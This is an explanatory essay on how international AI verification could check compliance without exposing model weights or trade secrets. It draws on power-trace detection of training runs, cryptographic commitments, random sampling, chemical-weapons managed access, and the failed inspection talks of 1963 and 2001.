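# Protecting model weights and trade secrets during international AI verification

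## What inspectors need to know and what developers and states need to hide

International AI verification means checking whether a state, and the companies on its territory, keep to agreed rules on building and using artificial intelligence. The rules are hypothetical so far. Proposals range from a limit on the computing power that goes into one model to safety tests before a wide release. All of them are hard to verify without putting the model itself at risk. A trained AI model consists of its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its output, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. An inspector allowed to read everything in a data centre could settle most questions about compliance, but could also copy the weights, which are the most valuable thing there.

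In the literature, the party under inspection is called the prover and the party that wants evidence is called the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, takes both terms from computer security, where they date to a 1985 paper by Shafi Goldwasser and others. The prover may be a company or a government that answers for its companies, and the verifier may be a rival government or a third party. In nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects as a third party on behalf of its members.

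In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and detailed scheme for monitoring AI training, Shavit (2023) also assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", which is willing to break the rule but only if it can still appear compliant. This makes the verifier's job easier, because the verifier only has to make cheating likely to be detected, not impossible.

### The claims

An agreement might call for evidence about which model ran on a given set of chips, whether a cluster (a large group of connected chips) was training a model or serving one, how large a training run was, or how a model scored on a test. Training is the long computation that sets the model's weights. Serving, or inference, is using the finished model to answer requests. The verifier has to look much deeper to check some of these claims than others.

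Inspectors need the least access to tell whether chips are training a model or serving one. Training on many chips proceeds in steps, roughly one a second, in which the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Serving has no such regular cycle because requests arrive irregularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this cycle in the electricity supply of a whole facility, using a meter outside the operator's control. The cycle's frequency drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, so the paper used a sonar method for tracking a changing frequency. When the operator made no attempt to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise the paper found, extreme variation in the work per step, hid training in up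 to 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of data revealed at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93–267% more computation for the same result.

All of those power traces came from a simulation, so nobody yet knows how the method fares at a real facility, and other loads with a similar rhythm set off the detector too. As a way of protecting secrets, though, it is hard to beat. No weights and no customer messages pass through a power meter. (The tempo does depend on model size and hardware layout, among other things, so a careful reader of the curve might still learn a little.)

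The size of a training run is harder to establish from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests estimating the number of operations from a facility's energy use, but acknowledges that such rough estimates may reveal only large violations. The prover's own records give a more exact count. But as Baker and colleagues note, the amount of computation depends on the model's architecture and training data, so the obvious way to prove the count is to disclose both.

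To show which model ran, the prover must link the activity of particular chips to a particular file. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps, which copy the traffic between machines in the data centre. It also describes evidence detailed enough to identify each pass through a model, the hardware that ran it and when it ran. Evidence that detailed contains business secrets and customer data.

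Testing a model involves the verifier's secrets as well as the prover's. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) want assurance that the right model is tested, that the process is safe for both sides, and that the test measures something worth knowing. Safety for the verifier depends partly on keeping the test secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and that a prover who has seen the questions can train the model to pass them.

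Everything so far concerns chips that the prover has declared. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims: the declared work happened as described, it has the properties that the rules demand, no other large-scale work ran on the declared clusters, and no hidden clusters exist. A rational cheater would exploit whichever claim is verified least well, so a regime is about as strong as its weakest part. The last two claims are much harder to support because they say that something did not happen. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that finite computing power makes this somewhat easier, since the more chip-hours the prover has accounted for, the less room remains for a violation. That argument works at known sites, but neither it nor any technique for protecting a declared site's secrets does much about chips that nobody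 has counted.

### The secrets, and who would gain from them

Baker and colleagues expect declarations about how chips are used to be far more sensitive than declarations about who owns them, because usage declarations would contain weights, data and code, which attract different thieves.

- Weights would go to a rival developer or a rival state, which would get the finished model for the price of a copy. Shavit observes that further copying leaves no trace and that the model can then run on humbler hardware than its training required.
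- Architecture and training methods interest competitors most. They may be worth more than the weights in the long run, because a competitor can put them into every later model of its own.
- Training data would save a competitor the cost of collecting and cleaning it. Where it includes personal records, the people in those records lose as well.
- Customer traffic, meaning the requests that users send and the answers they get, would tell an intelligence service what foreign firms and officials are working on. A commercial rival would learn who the customers are.
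- Military and intelligence uses would show an adversary what the other side can do and where it is weak. Even the location of chips may count here, as Harack and colleagues argue, because armed forces that depend on chips will not want an opponent to have the addresses. Baker and colleagues are less worried about that one: the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were, and lived with it.

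### The transparency-security trade-off

Political scientists have studied a version of this problem for weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit arms because inspectors who check for cheating also see other things while they are there. In their account, arming is expensive, and two states could usually reach the same balance of power at lower cost by agreement. Fear of cheating can't fully explain why they seldom do, because a state can always dispel that fear by letting inspectors in.

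In their formal model, state B might arm in secret and state A might monitor it. In the simplest case, where monitoring reveals nothing except whether B is arming, B will keep to a deal if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W-V)-k .$$

Here $k$ is the cost of an attempt to arm, $\lambda$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one period, and $\tau$ is the chance that monitoring reveals it. $S$ is how much the two sides together save if the deal holds rather than collapses. $W-V$ is the gap between B's position once armed and its position under punishment, and $\delta$ is the discount factor for the next period. The left side is what B stands to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it hopes to gain. Better monitoring raises only the left side, so B no longer gains on balance from cheating once $\tau$ reaches a minimum level, $\tau_{\min}$.

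Inspections can also reveal other things, such as the weak points of a base. The more A learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and above some level of inspection $\tau_{\max}$, A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if $\tau_{\min}\le\tau_{\max}$, which is not always the case. There must be a level of inspection that is likely enough to detect cheating and that exposes less than the deal is worth.

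Privacy tools act on the second half of that condition by reducing how much a given level of inspection exposes. This raises $\tau_{\max}$ but doesn't change the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring reveals only whether a side is complying, a deal is always available, however great the temptation, because the two sides can increase monitoring as much as they need.

That is a very strong theoretical case for privacy technology, but its assumptions fit AI imperfectly. In the model, B can always reveal enough to make detection certain. For a hidden data centre, that could mean searching a whole country, which is the kind of intrusive inspection that privacy tools were supposed to avoid. The model also has no false alarms, whereas power meters do produce them. Finally, it treats a leak as harmful because A could use the information in a conflict, but stolen weights are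 valuable even in peacetime while the treaty holds.

The historical evidence that this trade-off occurs is stronger than the evidence for how much arming it explains. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it believed the United States would use what they saw to help overthrow the regime. The resulting doubt about Iraq's weapons contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal how weak its forces were, and the most successful agreement covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements were also limited to weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. This figure shows that the trade-off arose in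 important cases, but it does not measure how much arming the trade-off caused. Domestic politics also matters. Uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make a deal possible, according to the New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

To judge how severe the trade-off is, Coe and Vaynman look at which other secrets are "colocated" with the thing under inspection. A ban on producing fissile material requires visits to a few large plants, while a ban on turning the material into weapons could require visits to many military bases and is therefore harder to agree. By this standard, the trade-off is severe for AI. A satellite might find a data centre, but the evidence of what it computed sits in the same machines as the weights and the customers' messages. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that a mechanism might face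 no trade-off at all if it showed compliance and nothing extraneous, a property they call specificity. Human inspectors could never really achieve this, but computation may make it possible.

### Fingerprints and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, commonly 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find two files that give the same string.

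A model with 400 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up about 200 GB. Its hash takes up 32 bytes, about six billion times less. A verifier can keep the hash for years without holding any usable part of the model. If the prover later produces a file and claims it is the model registered in January, anyone who can hash the file can check the claim.

A commitment adds one ingredient. In the scheme of *ReplayAudit* (2026), a company that trains a model for a client draws a fresh random number $\omega_i$ of 256 bits at each training step $i$, attaches it to the record $B_i$ of that step, and hands over

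$$c_i=\mathrm{BLAKE3}(B_i \,\|\, \omega_i),$$

where BLAKE3 is the name of a hash function. The random number, known as a salt, protects records that an outsider could guess. If a record contained only the word "training" or the word "serving", a curious verifier could hash both words and see which one matched. With 256 unknown bits attached, there are far too many candidates to try. To open the commitment, the prover reveals the record and its salt, and the verifier repeats the calculation. The prover is free to keep the record secret until then but can no longer change it.

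A prover can commit to a false record, and *ReplayAudit* states that a valid hash does not certify that the work took place. So something has to connect the record to the hardware. In Shavit's design, the chips occasionally log a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the prover has to supply a training record that leads to the same weights when someone re-runs it. A hash also tests only whether two pieces of data are identical, so it can't show that a model is small, safe, or nearly the same as another one.

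### Checking a random sample

Re-running all the work of a large data centre would take another large data centre. The verifier therefore picks committed records at random. Suppose a fraction $f$ of them breaks the rules and the verifier checks $k$. Each pick is clean with probability $1-f$, all $k$ picks are clean with probability $(1-f)^k$, and the chance of catching at least one bad record is

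$$1-(1-f)^k .$$

With $f=0.1\%$ and $k=3{,}000$, this comes to about 95%. The formula does not include the total number of records, so 3,000 checks give the same confidence for a billion records as for a million. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about $3/f$ checks. If the verifier never picks the same record twice, the probability is slightly higher. The exact expression in *ReplayAudit* gives 97% for 3,000 checks of 10,000 records, ten of them bad.

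*SciCheck* (2026) tested the formula on forged training runs, in which some segments of the computation had never taken place, by checking ten segments of each run. With a tenth of the run forged, the formula predicts that at most 35% of forgeries pass, and between 31% and 49% did. With 30% forged, the prediction was 3% and the result was 2–4%. With half forged, none passed. The excess in the first case seems to be bad luck, since 21 of the 22 forgeries that passed did so because all ten checks missed the forged segments. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calculates a detection rate of about 65% for a similar case, in which a tenth of 1,000 blocks are tampered with and ten are checked. Ten checks take little work, but they are not enough to catch a small forgery reliably.

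The formula assumes that the prover fixes the records before the draw and cannot predict it, which is the purpose of the commitments. It also assumes that the verifier recognises every bad record it draws. If the check identifies a bad record only half the time, the 95% above falls to 78%. Sampling also cannot detect work that the prover never recorded, because that work is not in the pool.

Sampling also works much better for some rules than for others. A forbidden training run leaves many records, so a modest sample will probably include one. If only one request in a million is forbidden, 3,000 checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding it. Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues consider only activities that occupy thousands of chips for months.

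Sampling limits how much customer traffic the verifier sees, but it does not protect model weights. Opening 3,000 records out of a million exposes only 0.3% of the conversations. Re-running even one record, however, generally takes the whole model, so one careless check can expose all the weights. Each check therefore has to give the verifier the result without revealing the records or the weights.

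Four kinds of tools are meant to let inspectors check compliance without learning the host's secrets. Managed access rules let the host cover or withhold sensitive items during an inspection, as long as it still shows that it complies. Confidential computing uses chips that keep data encrypted and isolated while a program works on it, so an agreed test can run on weights the tester never sees. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An auditing environment is a sealed set of computers on the host's premises that checks secret records and releases only an agreed result.

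## Chemical weapons inspections: managed access in practice

Managed access has been part of international law since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. The treaty bans chemical weapons, but many of the chemicals used to make them also have ordinary industrial uses. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) therefore have to enter commercial plants whose owners have recipes to protect, and managed access lets the host hide anything unrelated to chemical weapons.

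Most chemical weapons inspections are routine visits to sites that states have declared. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that any member state with serious suspicions can request a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, declared or undeclared. The host has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can block the request, according to the OPCW's background paper for the United Nations, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025). An AI agreement would need a similar kind of inspection for undeclared data centres.

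### From notice to access

Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex sets the rules for a challenge inspection. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site gives the full text under the heading *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The accusing state names the site and says what it suspects and why. It also draws a perimeter, which must be at least 10 metres outside any building or security fence it wants to include. No inspector may be a citizen of the accusing or host state. The accusing state may send an observer, who can talk to their embassy throughout but sees only what the host state allows.

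If the host dislikes the perimeter, it can propose another, which must contain the whole of the first. The two sides then negotiate while the clock runs:

| Hours after the inspectors enter the country | Latest point at which this must happen |
|---|---|
| −12 | The host learns which site they want to see |
| 12 | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The host accepts the perimeter or proposes another |
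| 36 | The inspectors reach the perimeter and start watching the exits themselves |
| 108 | The inspectors get access inside, whether or not the two sides have agreed on a perimeter |

The 108 hours consist of 36 hours to reach the site and 72 hours of further negotiation there, after which the host's perimeter becomes final. The inspection itself may take up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

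A host that uses every delay therefore has at least 120 hours between learning the name of the site and letting anyone in. To limit what the host can do in that time, inspectors at the perimeter may photograph traffic and search departing vehicles under managed access, but they may not search people or the private cars in which people leave. They may also take air, soil, wipe and effluent samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. Even five days may not be enough to remove all the evidence, because a chemical plant is hard to clean completely and traces can remain in its soil and drains.

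### What the host may hide, and what it owes in return

Before they go in, the inspectors hear from the host which equipment, documents and areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to the accusation. They then draw up a plan, starting with the least intrusive procedures that will do. Part X gives seven examples of what the host may do to protect itself:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- put shrouds over sensitive displays, stores and equipment;
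- put shrouds over computers and other electronic systems;
- log off computers and turn off devices that display data;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists, or the breakdown products of those chemicals;
- limit inspectors to a certain number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms in a sensitive building, which the inspectors choose themselves (the treaty's term is "random selective access");
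- in exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site.

A host that covers equipment or closes off areas must make "every reasonable effort" to show that they have nothing to do with the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It must also allow as much access as its constitutional rules on property and searches permit. It can invoke national security to protect a secret, but not to conceal a violation.

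The weakness of managed access is that a host may make a reasonable effort to show compliance and still prove nothing. Inspectors can't remove a shroud themselves, but their report must assess how much access and cooperation they got, so there will be a record if the host hides too much. The host sees a draft within 20 days and can ask the OPCW not to circulate confidential data unrelated to chemical weapons, but the OPCW makes the final decision.

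A separate set of rules, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, covers what inspectors still learn under managed access. They may ask only for what their task requires and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one plant can stay locked up there. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the annex itself forbids them to disclose confidential information even after they leave. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about activities on its territory.

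If confidential information leaks, the Director-General investigates, must discipline the staff responsible and, in serious cases, may waive their immunity from prosecution. OPCW (2017) sets out more detailed procedures for alleged breaches. A special commission handles disputes between a state and the organisation. But the annex exempts the organisation from liability for leaks by its staff, so the owner of a stolen secret can't recover the loss from it. This exemption may be tolerable for a chemical process, since a thief would still need a plant to use it, but stolen model weights are already the finished product.

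### An instrument that shows only matches

Inspectors analyse samples with a portable gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture into its components and records a characteristic pattern, or spectrum, for each. With the full data on a sample from a commercial reactor, a competent chemist could work out much of what the plant makes and how.

Software protects trade secrets during chemical analysis. *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a Bureau of Industry and Security guide for American companies, describes a program called AMDIS that extracts the spectrum of each component and compares it with spectra in the OPCW's database. The program counts a match of more than 80% as an identification. The final result displays only the compound that the inspectors were looking for. The equipment can detect listed chemicals down to 1–10 parts per million but can't measure their quantities.

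The OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010) requires that analytical instruments be able to suppress information unrelated to the inspection, and that the host be able to verify this when the inspectors enter the country. The instruments must work with "dual-mode software for blinding" and must not contain hidden data storage. The OPCW certifies the software for each kind of inspection, and member states may examine it. The host can refuse any instrument that doesn't match its approved description.

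The inspectors bring the instrument, and the host can check it. AI verification needs a device that both sides accept and that takes in secret material but gives out only an agreed answer. This instrument is probably the closest thing to that in arms control.

OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, an overview from the organisation's laboratory, warns that the restricted mode may prevent chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample. A forbidden chemical will not produce a match if it is missing from the database, which held data on about 5,000 compounds when the overview appeared. False positives are also a problem, because wrongly reporting a chemical weapon has diplomatic consequences. When inspectors investigate an actual attack, they don't limit themselves to listed chemicals.

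National law can restrict the analysis further. If on-site results are inconclusive, the treaty requires at least two OPCW-designated laboratories to test the sample, but American law forbids sending samples from American plants abroad for analysis. In 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the United States had exactly two such laboratories, one of which belonged to the Army. Testing samples only in American laboratories may reassure American companies, but a foreign government that suspected the United States of cheating would find the results less convincing.

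### The record since 1997

By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industrial inspections in more than 80 countries, or about 170 a year. This is good evidence that companies and governments can tolerate foreign inspectors in sensitive plants. It is weaker evidence for the match-only instrument, because sampling is much rarer. The OPCW laboratory's overview, with data to 2014, reports only eight to ten sampling missions a year.

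The number of inspections isn't a measure of how many secrets have leaked. At least one breach is public, announced by the OPCW in February 2020 after an investigation found that two former inspectors had breached their confidentiality obligations over its inquiry into a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. That case arose from a dispute about the inquiry's findings, so it is weak evidence of how safe a company's trade secrets are.

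As of October 2025, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection. States that suspected violations have instead asked for other kinds of missions. *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), a report by the OPCW's Director-General, mentions such missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. After the Douma attack in April 2018, a coalition led by the United States bombed sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law-journal article, argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

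Thirteen inspectors practised challenge inspection scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia in May 2025, according to an OPCW report. But the report also shows that many governments have prepared little. Of 193 member states, 51 had not designated the points of entry that inspectors would use, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies, although the treaty requires both.

This leaves a large gap in the evidence. Routine inspections test managed access on hosts that have declared a site and expect visitors. Nobody has seen how the seven protections work when the host is hiding something and has five days to prepare. The Syrian case is not encouraging about undeclared sites either. The OPCW verified the destruction of everything Syria declared, more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, but could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and it now says that the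 former government tried to mislead it about the extent of the programme. (Talks on an inspection protocol for biological weapons failed in 2001, so there is no second treaty of this kind to learn from.)

### The same rules at a data centre

Suppose that inspectors arrive at a data centre under these rules to find out whether a forbidden training run is going on there.

The protections for offices would carry over well to AI inspections. The host could clear away training plans, wipe whiteboards and let only one inspector into the rooms where researchers work. An inspector could not memorise billions of weights, but could remember a useful idea about architecture or training, which may fit in a sentence. For protecting such ideas, the old methods (fewer visitors, secrecy agreements, no notes on unrelated matters) are about as good as anything available.

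Shrouds would also work for some purposes. The host could cover an unusual cooling system or the labels on its network equipment and still let inspectors count racks, transformers and cooling units. It could lift part of a cover to show that a rack holds storage drives and no AI chips. Inspectors could photograph serial numbers and leave the pictures locked up on site. The OPCW's approved equipment includes fibre-optic seals, and similar seals could close a rack that the host says is out of use. These measures help establish how much computing power is there, but not what the chips are doing, because a rack looks much the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

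Measurements at the perimeter could help with that. A power meter on the supply line would be roughly equivalent to sampling a factory's effluent. Kimpson and colleagues detected most training runs from a day or less of simulated power data. The 72 hours that inspectors may spend negotiating at the perimeter would therefore be more than enough, if the method works at real facilities and the treaty allows the meter. However, a host with five days' warning could pause the run.

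Random selection is harder to transfer than it looks. Take a site with 40 halls, two of which are doing forbidden work. Inspectors who enter 10 halls of their choice have a chance of

$$1-\frac{30\times 29}{40\times 39}\approx 44\%$$

of entering at least one of the two, and 20 halls would raise this to 76%. In a chemical plant, the reactor stays where it is once the inspectors have chosen. In a data centre, the operator can stop a job in one hall and resume it in another while the inspectors are walking over. The draw means something only if the evidence is fixed beforehand, and for computation that requires commitments to records of the work.

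Part X's rules on computers would not work at all for AI inspections. A chemical plant's computers may hold the order book or the process settings, but the proof of a violation is in the pipes, so the host can log off and cover the screens without hiding much that matters. In a data centre, the weights, training data and logs are the evidence. A host that applied the rules literally could shroud every server and switch off every display, leaving inspectors only the building to examine.

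The host would still have to give inspectors some other proof of compliance, but the treaty's suggestions don't help much. Inspectors can look through a doorway and see that a tank is empty, but they can't check model weights this way, because showing part of the weights gives that part away and proves little about the rest. Proving that a hidden computation was permissible requires another computation that reads the secret data and reports a result.

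A hash comparison would be the simplest AI version of the match-only instrument. A program could hash the weights in memory, compare the result with a register of declared models, and display only "match" or "no match". But the chemical database lists forbidden substances, while a register of hashes can contain only models that somebody has already declared, so "no match" could mean a violation or a harmless update from the previous night. There is also no equivalent reference list for models that are "too large" or "too dangerous". To check rules of that kind, the program would have to calculate something about the model, and both sides would have to agree in advance on what it calculates and how much the result reveals.

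Where the program runs also matters. Chemists inject no more than two microlitres of a liquid sample into their own machine. An AI inspector's machine would need the whole model, which the host is very unlikely to hand over, but if the program runs on the host's machine, the host can control what answer it gives.

The timetable also does not suit computers. An operator can overwrite a disk in far less than 120 hours, and a properly overwritten disk, unlike a scrubbed reactor, leaves inspectors little to sample. Watching the gates would not stop data from leaving. The 200 GB model from the earlier example would take 16 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, and it would fit on a drive in the pocket of an employee whom the inspectors may not search. Commitments also reduce the problem of deletion. If the verifier already holds a hash of each record, the host can still delete a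 record but cannot credibly deny that it existed.

### What AI proposals would have inspectors do

Most proposals for AI verification involve sending people to the site. Wasil and colleagues discuss inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which depend on the host's consent. In Shavit's scheme, the verifier examines a random sample of chips for the weight snapshots they have logged. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes, and the others rely on security features built into chips or on monitoring devices attached to them.

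The proposals give people much less access to what is on the machines. Harack and colleagues' doubts about human inspectors apply to managed access in general. Shrouds and secrecy agreements reduce what inspectors pick up, but inspectors still see whatever is in front of them. Designs for AI verification therefore tend to have a machine, such as a sealed computer on the host's premises, examine the records.

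That still leaves plenty of physical work. A network tap monitors only the cable it is attached to, so somebody has to make sure there isn't a second cable. Somebody also has to check that the chips in a rack are the declared ones and that nobody has opened the monitoring device. Chemical weapons inspectors already do similar jobs with seals and approved instruments, and the host reveals little by allowing them.

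Such equipment would also have to stay in place between visits, because a large training run can last for months and inspectors would see only a small part of it during an 84-hour inspection.

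## The 1963 test ban and the 2001 biological weapons protocol: inspections refused

The chemical industry came to accept foreign inspectors, but governments have refused inspections in other fields. In 1963 the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors to look for underground nuclear tests. In 2001 the United States rejected a system of visits to laboratories and vaccine plants. Both governments said the visitors might learn too much. Writers on AI cite the two cases because, as an article in War on the Rocks argues, monitoring AI could expose valuable secrets along with evidence of compliance.

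### Telling a test from an earthquake

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Countries could detect tests in the atmosphere from a distance, but underground tests were harder to identify because they shake the ground much as earthquakes do. Seismographs abroad could record a tremor without showing whether an explosion or an earthquake had caused it. Under the ban, inspectors would therefore visit the site of a suspicious tremor to look for signs of a test.

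The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought this unnecessary. In July 1962 he told the American ambassador that the United States had already detected an unannounced Soviet underground test from outside the Soviet Union, according to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian. (One detected test is little evidence of how many others would go unnoticed.) He also offered to put three unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes", on Soviet soil.

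Kennedy (1963) had objected to the location of the three stations in his private *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* the month before. All three lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes, so they would do little to show which tremors were natural, though they would detect more of them. Kennedy wanted several stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent, and regular visits by foreign observers with portable seismometers. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told him that even black boxes could not replace inspections, because so little was known about Soviet earthquakes.

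The number of inspections mattered because inspectors could visit only a small sample of the unexplained tremors. Suppose instruments left 50 tremors a year unexplained and one was a test. Inspectors who chose at random would have a 6% chance of visiting the right site with three inspections and a 14% chance with seven. They could improve the odds by starting with the most suspicious tremors, such as those in regions that rarely have earthquakes. Kennedy therefore objected when Khrushchev wanted to confine inspections to earthquake zones. Three and seven were both political judgments about how much doubt to accept, as War on the Rocks points out, and neither number came from a seismologist.

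### From three inspections to none

The two sides had been bargaining over the number for years:

| Date | American request per year | Soviet offer per year |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |
| July 1963 | 7 | 0 |

The Soviet Union also withdrew its offer for a time in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. Khrushchev renewed the offer in December 1962, apparently after a misunderstanding. He believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered to settle for two to four inspections, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Dean had been talking informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter.

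Inspectors travelling to the site of a tremor might pass military bases, and the site itself might be next to one. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable security measures on the journey, as long as the inspectors could confirm where they were and examine a limited area freely. He also thought the two sides could make some arrangement for sensitive defence sites. These terms were a rough form of managed access, decades before the chemical weapons treaty.

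Khrushchev didn't trust American promises not to spy. On 15 July 1963 he told Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, that they reminded him of a cat that said it would eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head, according to the American record in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*.

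At the same meeting, Khrushchev said he would no longer accept even two or three inspections. He proposed instead to ban tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Excluding underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin, as the JFK Library explains in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States and Britain had put forward a similar treaty in August 1962, and Kennedy had told Harriman to seek one if a complete ban proved impossible. The negotiators initialled the treaty ten days after the meeting.

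### How much secrecy explains in 1963

Khrushchev's behaviour supports the view that secrecy was decisive. He would accept foreign-approved machines on Soviet soil but not foreign inspectors, and he signed once the treaty no longer required inspections. The American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, privately reached much the same view. He reported in 1962 that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but probably cared more about hiding how weak he was. The second motive seems likelier, since Khrushchev had just told Thompson that the Americans already knew where his few rocket bases were.

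Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the changes in the Soviet offer. The first offer of three inspections came only three months after a summit collapsed over the U-2, an American spy plane, when Soviet fear of espionage should have been at its height. In January 1963 Khrushchev wrote that inspections were unnecessary and that he had offered a few only for the sake of an agreement. On that account, the offer was a political concession that he could withdraw if it brought him nothing.

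Washington also refused to move far enough. In March 1963 its chief disarmament official, William Foster, said the United States would not settle for two to four inspections. Yet Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven inspections "should not be impossible to resolve", according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. An April 1963 newspaper report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, mentions a compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year.

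Domestic politics made it harder for Kennedy to compromise. He needed the Senate's consent, and his administration assured senators that the United States should never accept "illusory" obligations, according to the record of the Senate hearing *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to resume testing since he took office. Nineteen senators voted against even the treaty that required no inspections, while 80 voted for it.

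It also seems that neither side was counting on a complete ban. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to the official documents, in 1962 Kennedy considered supporting a British plan with fewer inspections. He was fairly sure that Moscow would reject it and wanted Moscow to take the blame. Khrushchev doubted that the Pentagon wanted a ban. In August 1963, the month the three governments signed the treaty, American agencies began preparing for larger underground tests. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of US-Soviet cooperation, attributes the troubles of the earlier talks to doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing and a contest for public opinion.

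Soviet secrecy was probably why the Soviet Union offered only three inspections, but the treaty included none partly because the United States refused that offer. Better protection against spying would not have settled how many inspections the Senate would consider enough.

### What the biological weapons protocol would have required

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no formal system of verification. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty that would provide for inspections and other checks. Six years later they had a 343-page draft, with disputed passages in square brackets. In March 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a shorter compromise.

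Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The Composite Protocol Text*, support Tóth's draft and go through its requirements in detail. Each state would first declare any offensive biological weapons programme it had run between 1946 and the date when it joined the convention. It would also declare its defensive work over the ten years before the protocol took effect. Every year after that, it would have to report on:

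- programmes for defence against biological weapons, with a summary of their research;
- laboratories with the highest level of containment, which keeps dangerous organisms from escaping;
- high-containment laboratories larger than 100 square metres that made vaccines or certain other products, or genetically modified any of the organisms and toxins on the protocol's list;
- larger facilities for containing plant diseases;
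- certain other work with listed organisms and toxins;
- certain plants that made vaccines, microorganisms or biological pest controls.

A new organisation would check the declarations by making at most 120 visits a year worldwide. Normally, 60 to 90 of these would be to declared sites chosen at random. No state would receive more than seven random visits a year, and no site more than three in five years. The host state would decide how much the visitors could see. Other visits would help states with their declarations or clear up questions about them.

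A state that suspected another of cheating could ask for an investigation, but investigating a suspect facility would require the support of a majority of the organisation's Executive Council. This would make an investigation much harder to start than under the chemical weapons treaty, where an inspection goes ahead unless a majority votes to stop it. The host would have to make every reasonable effort to show that it was complying, but it would make the final decision on access.

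### Washington's objections

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. The State Department release *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (International Information Programs, 2001) gives his full statement.

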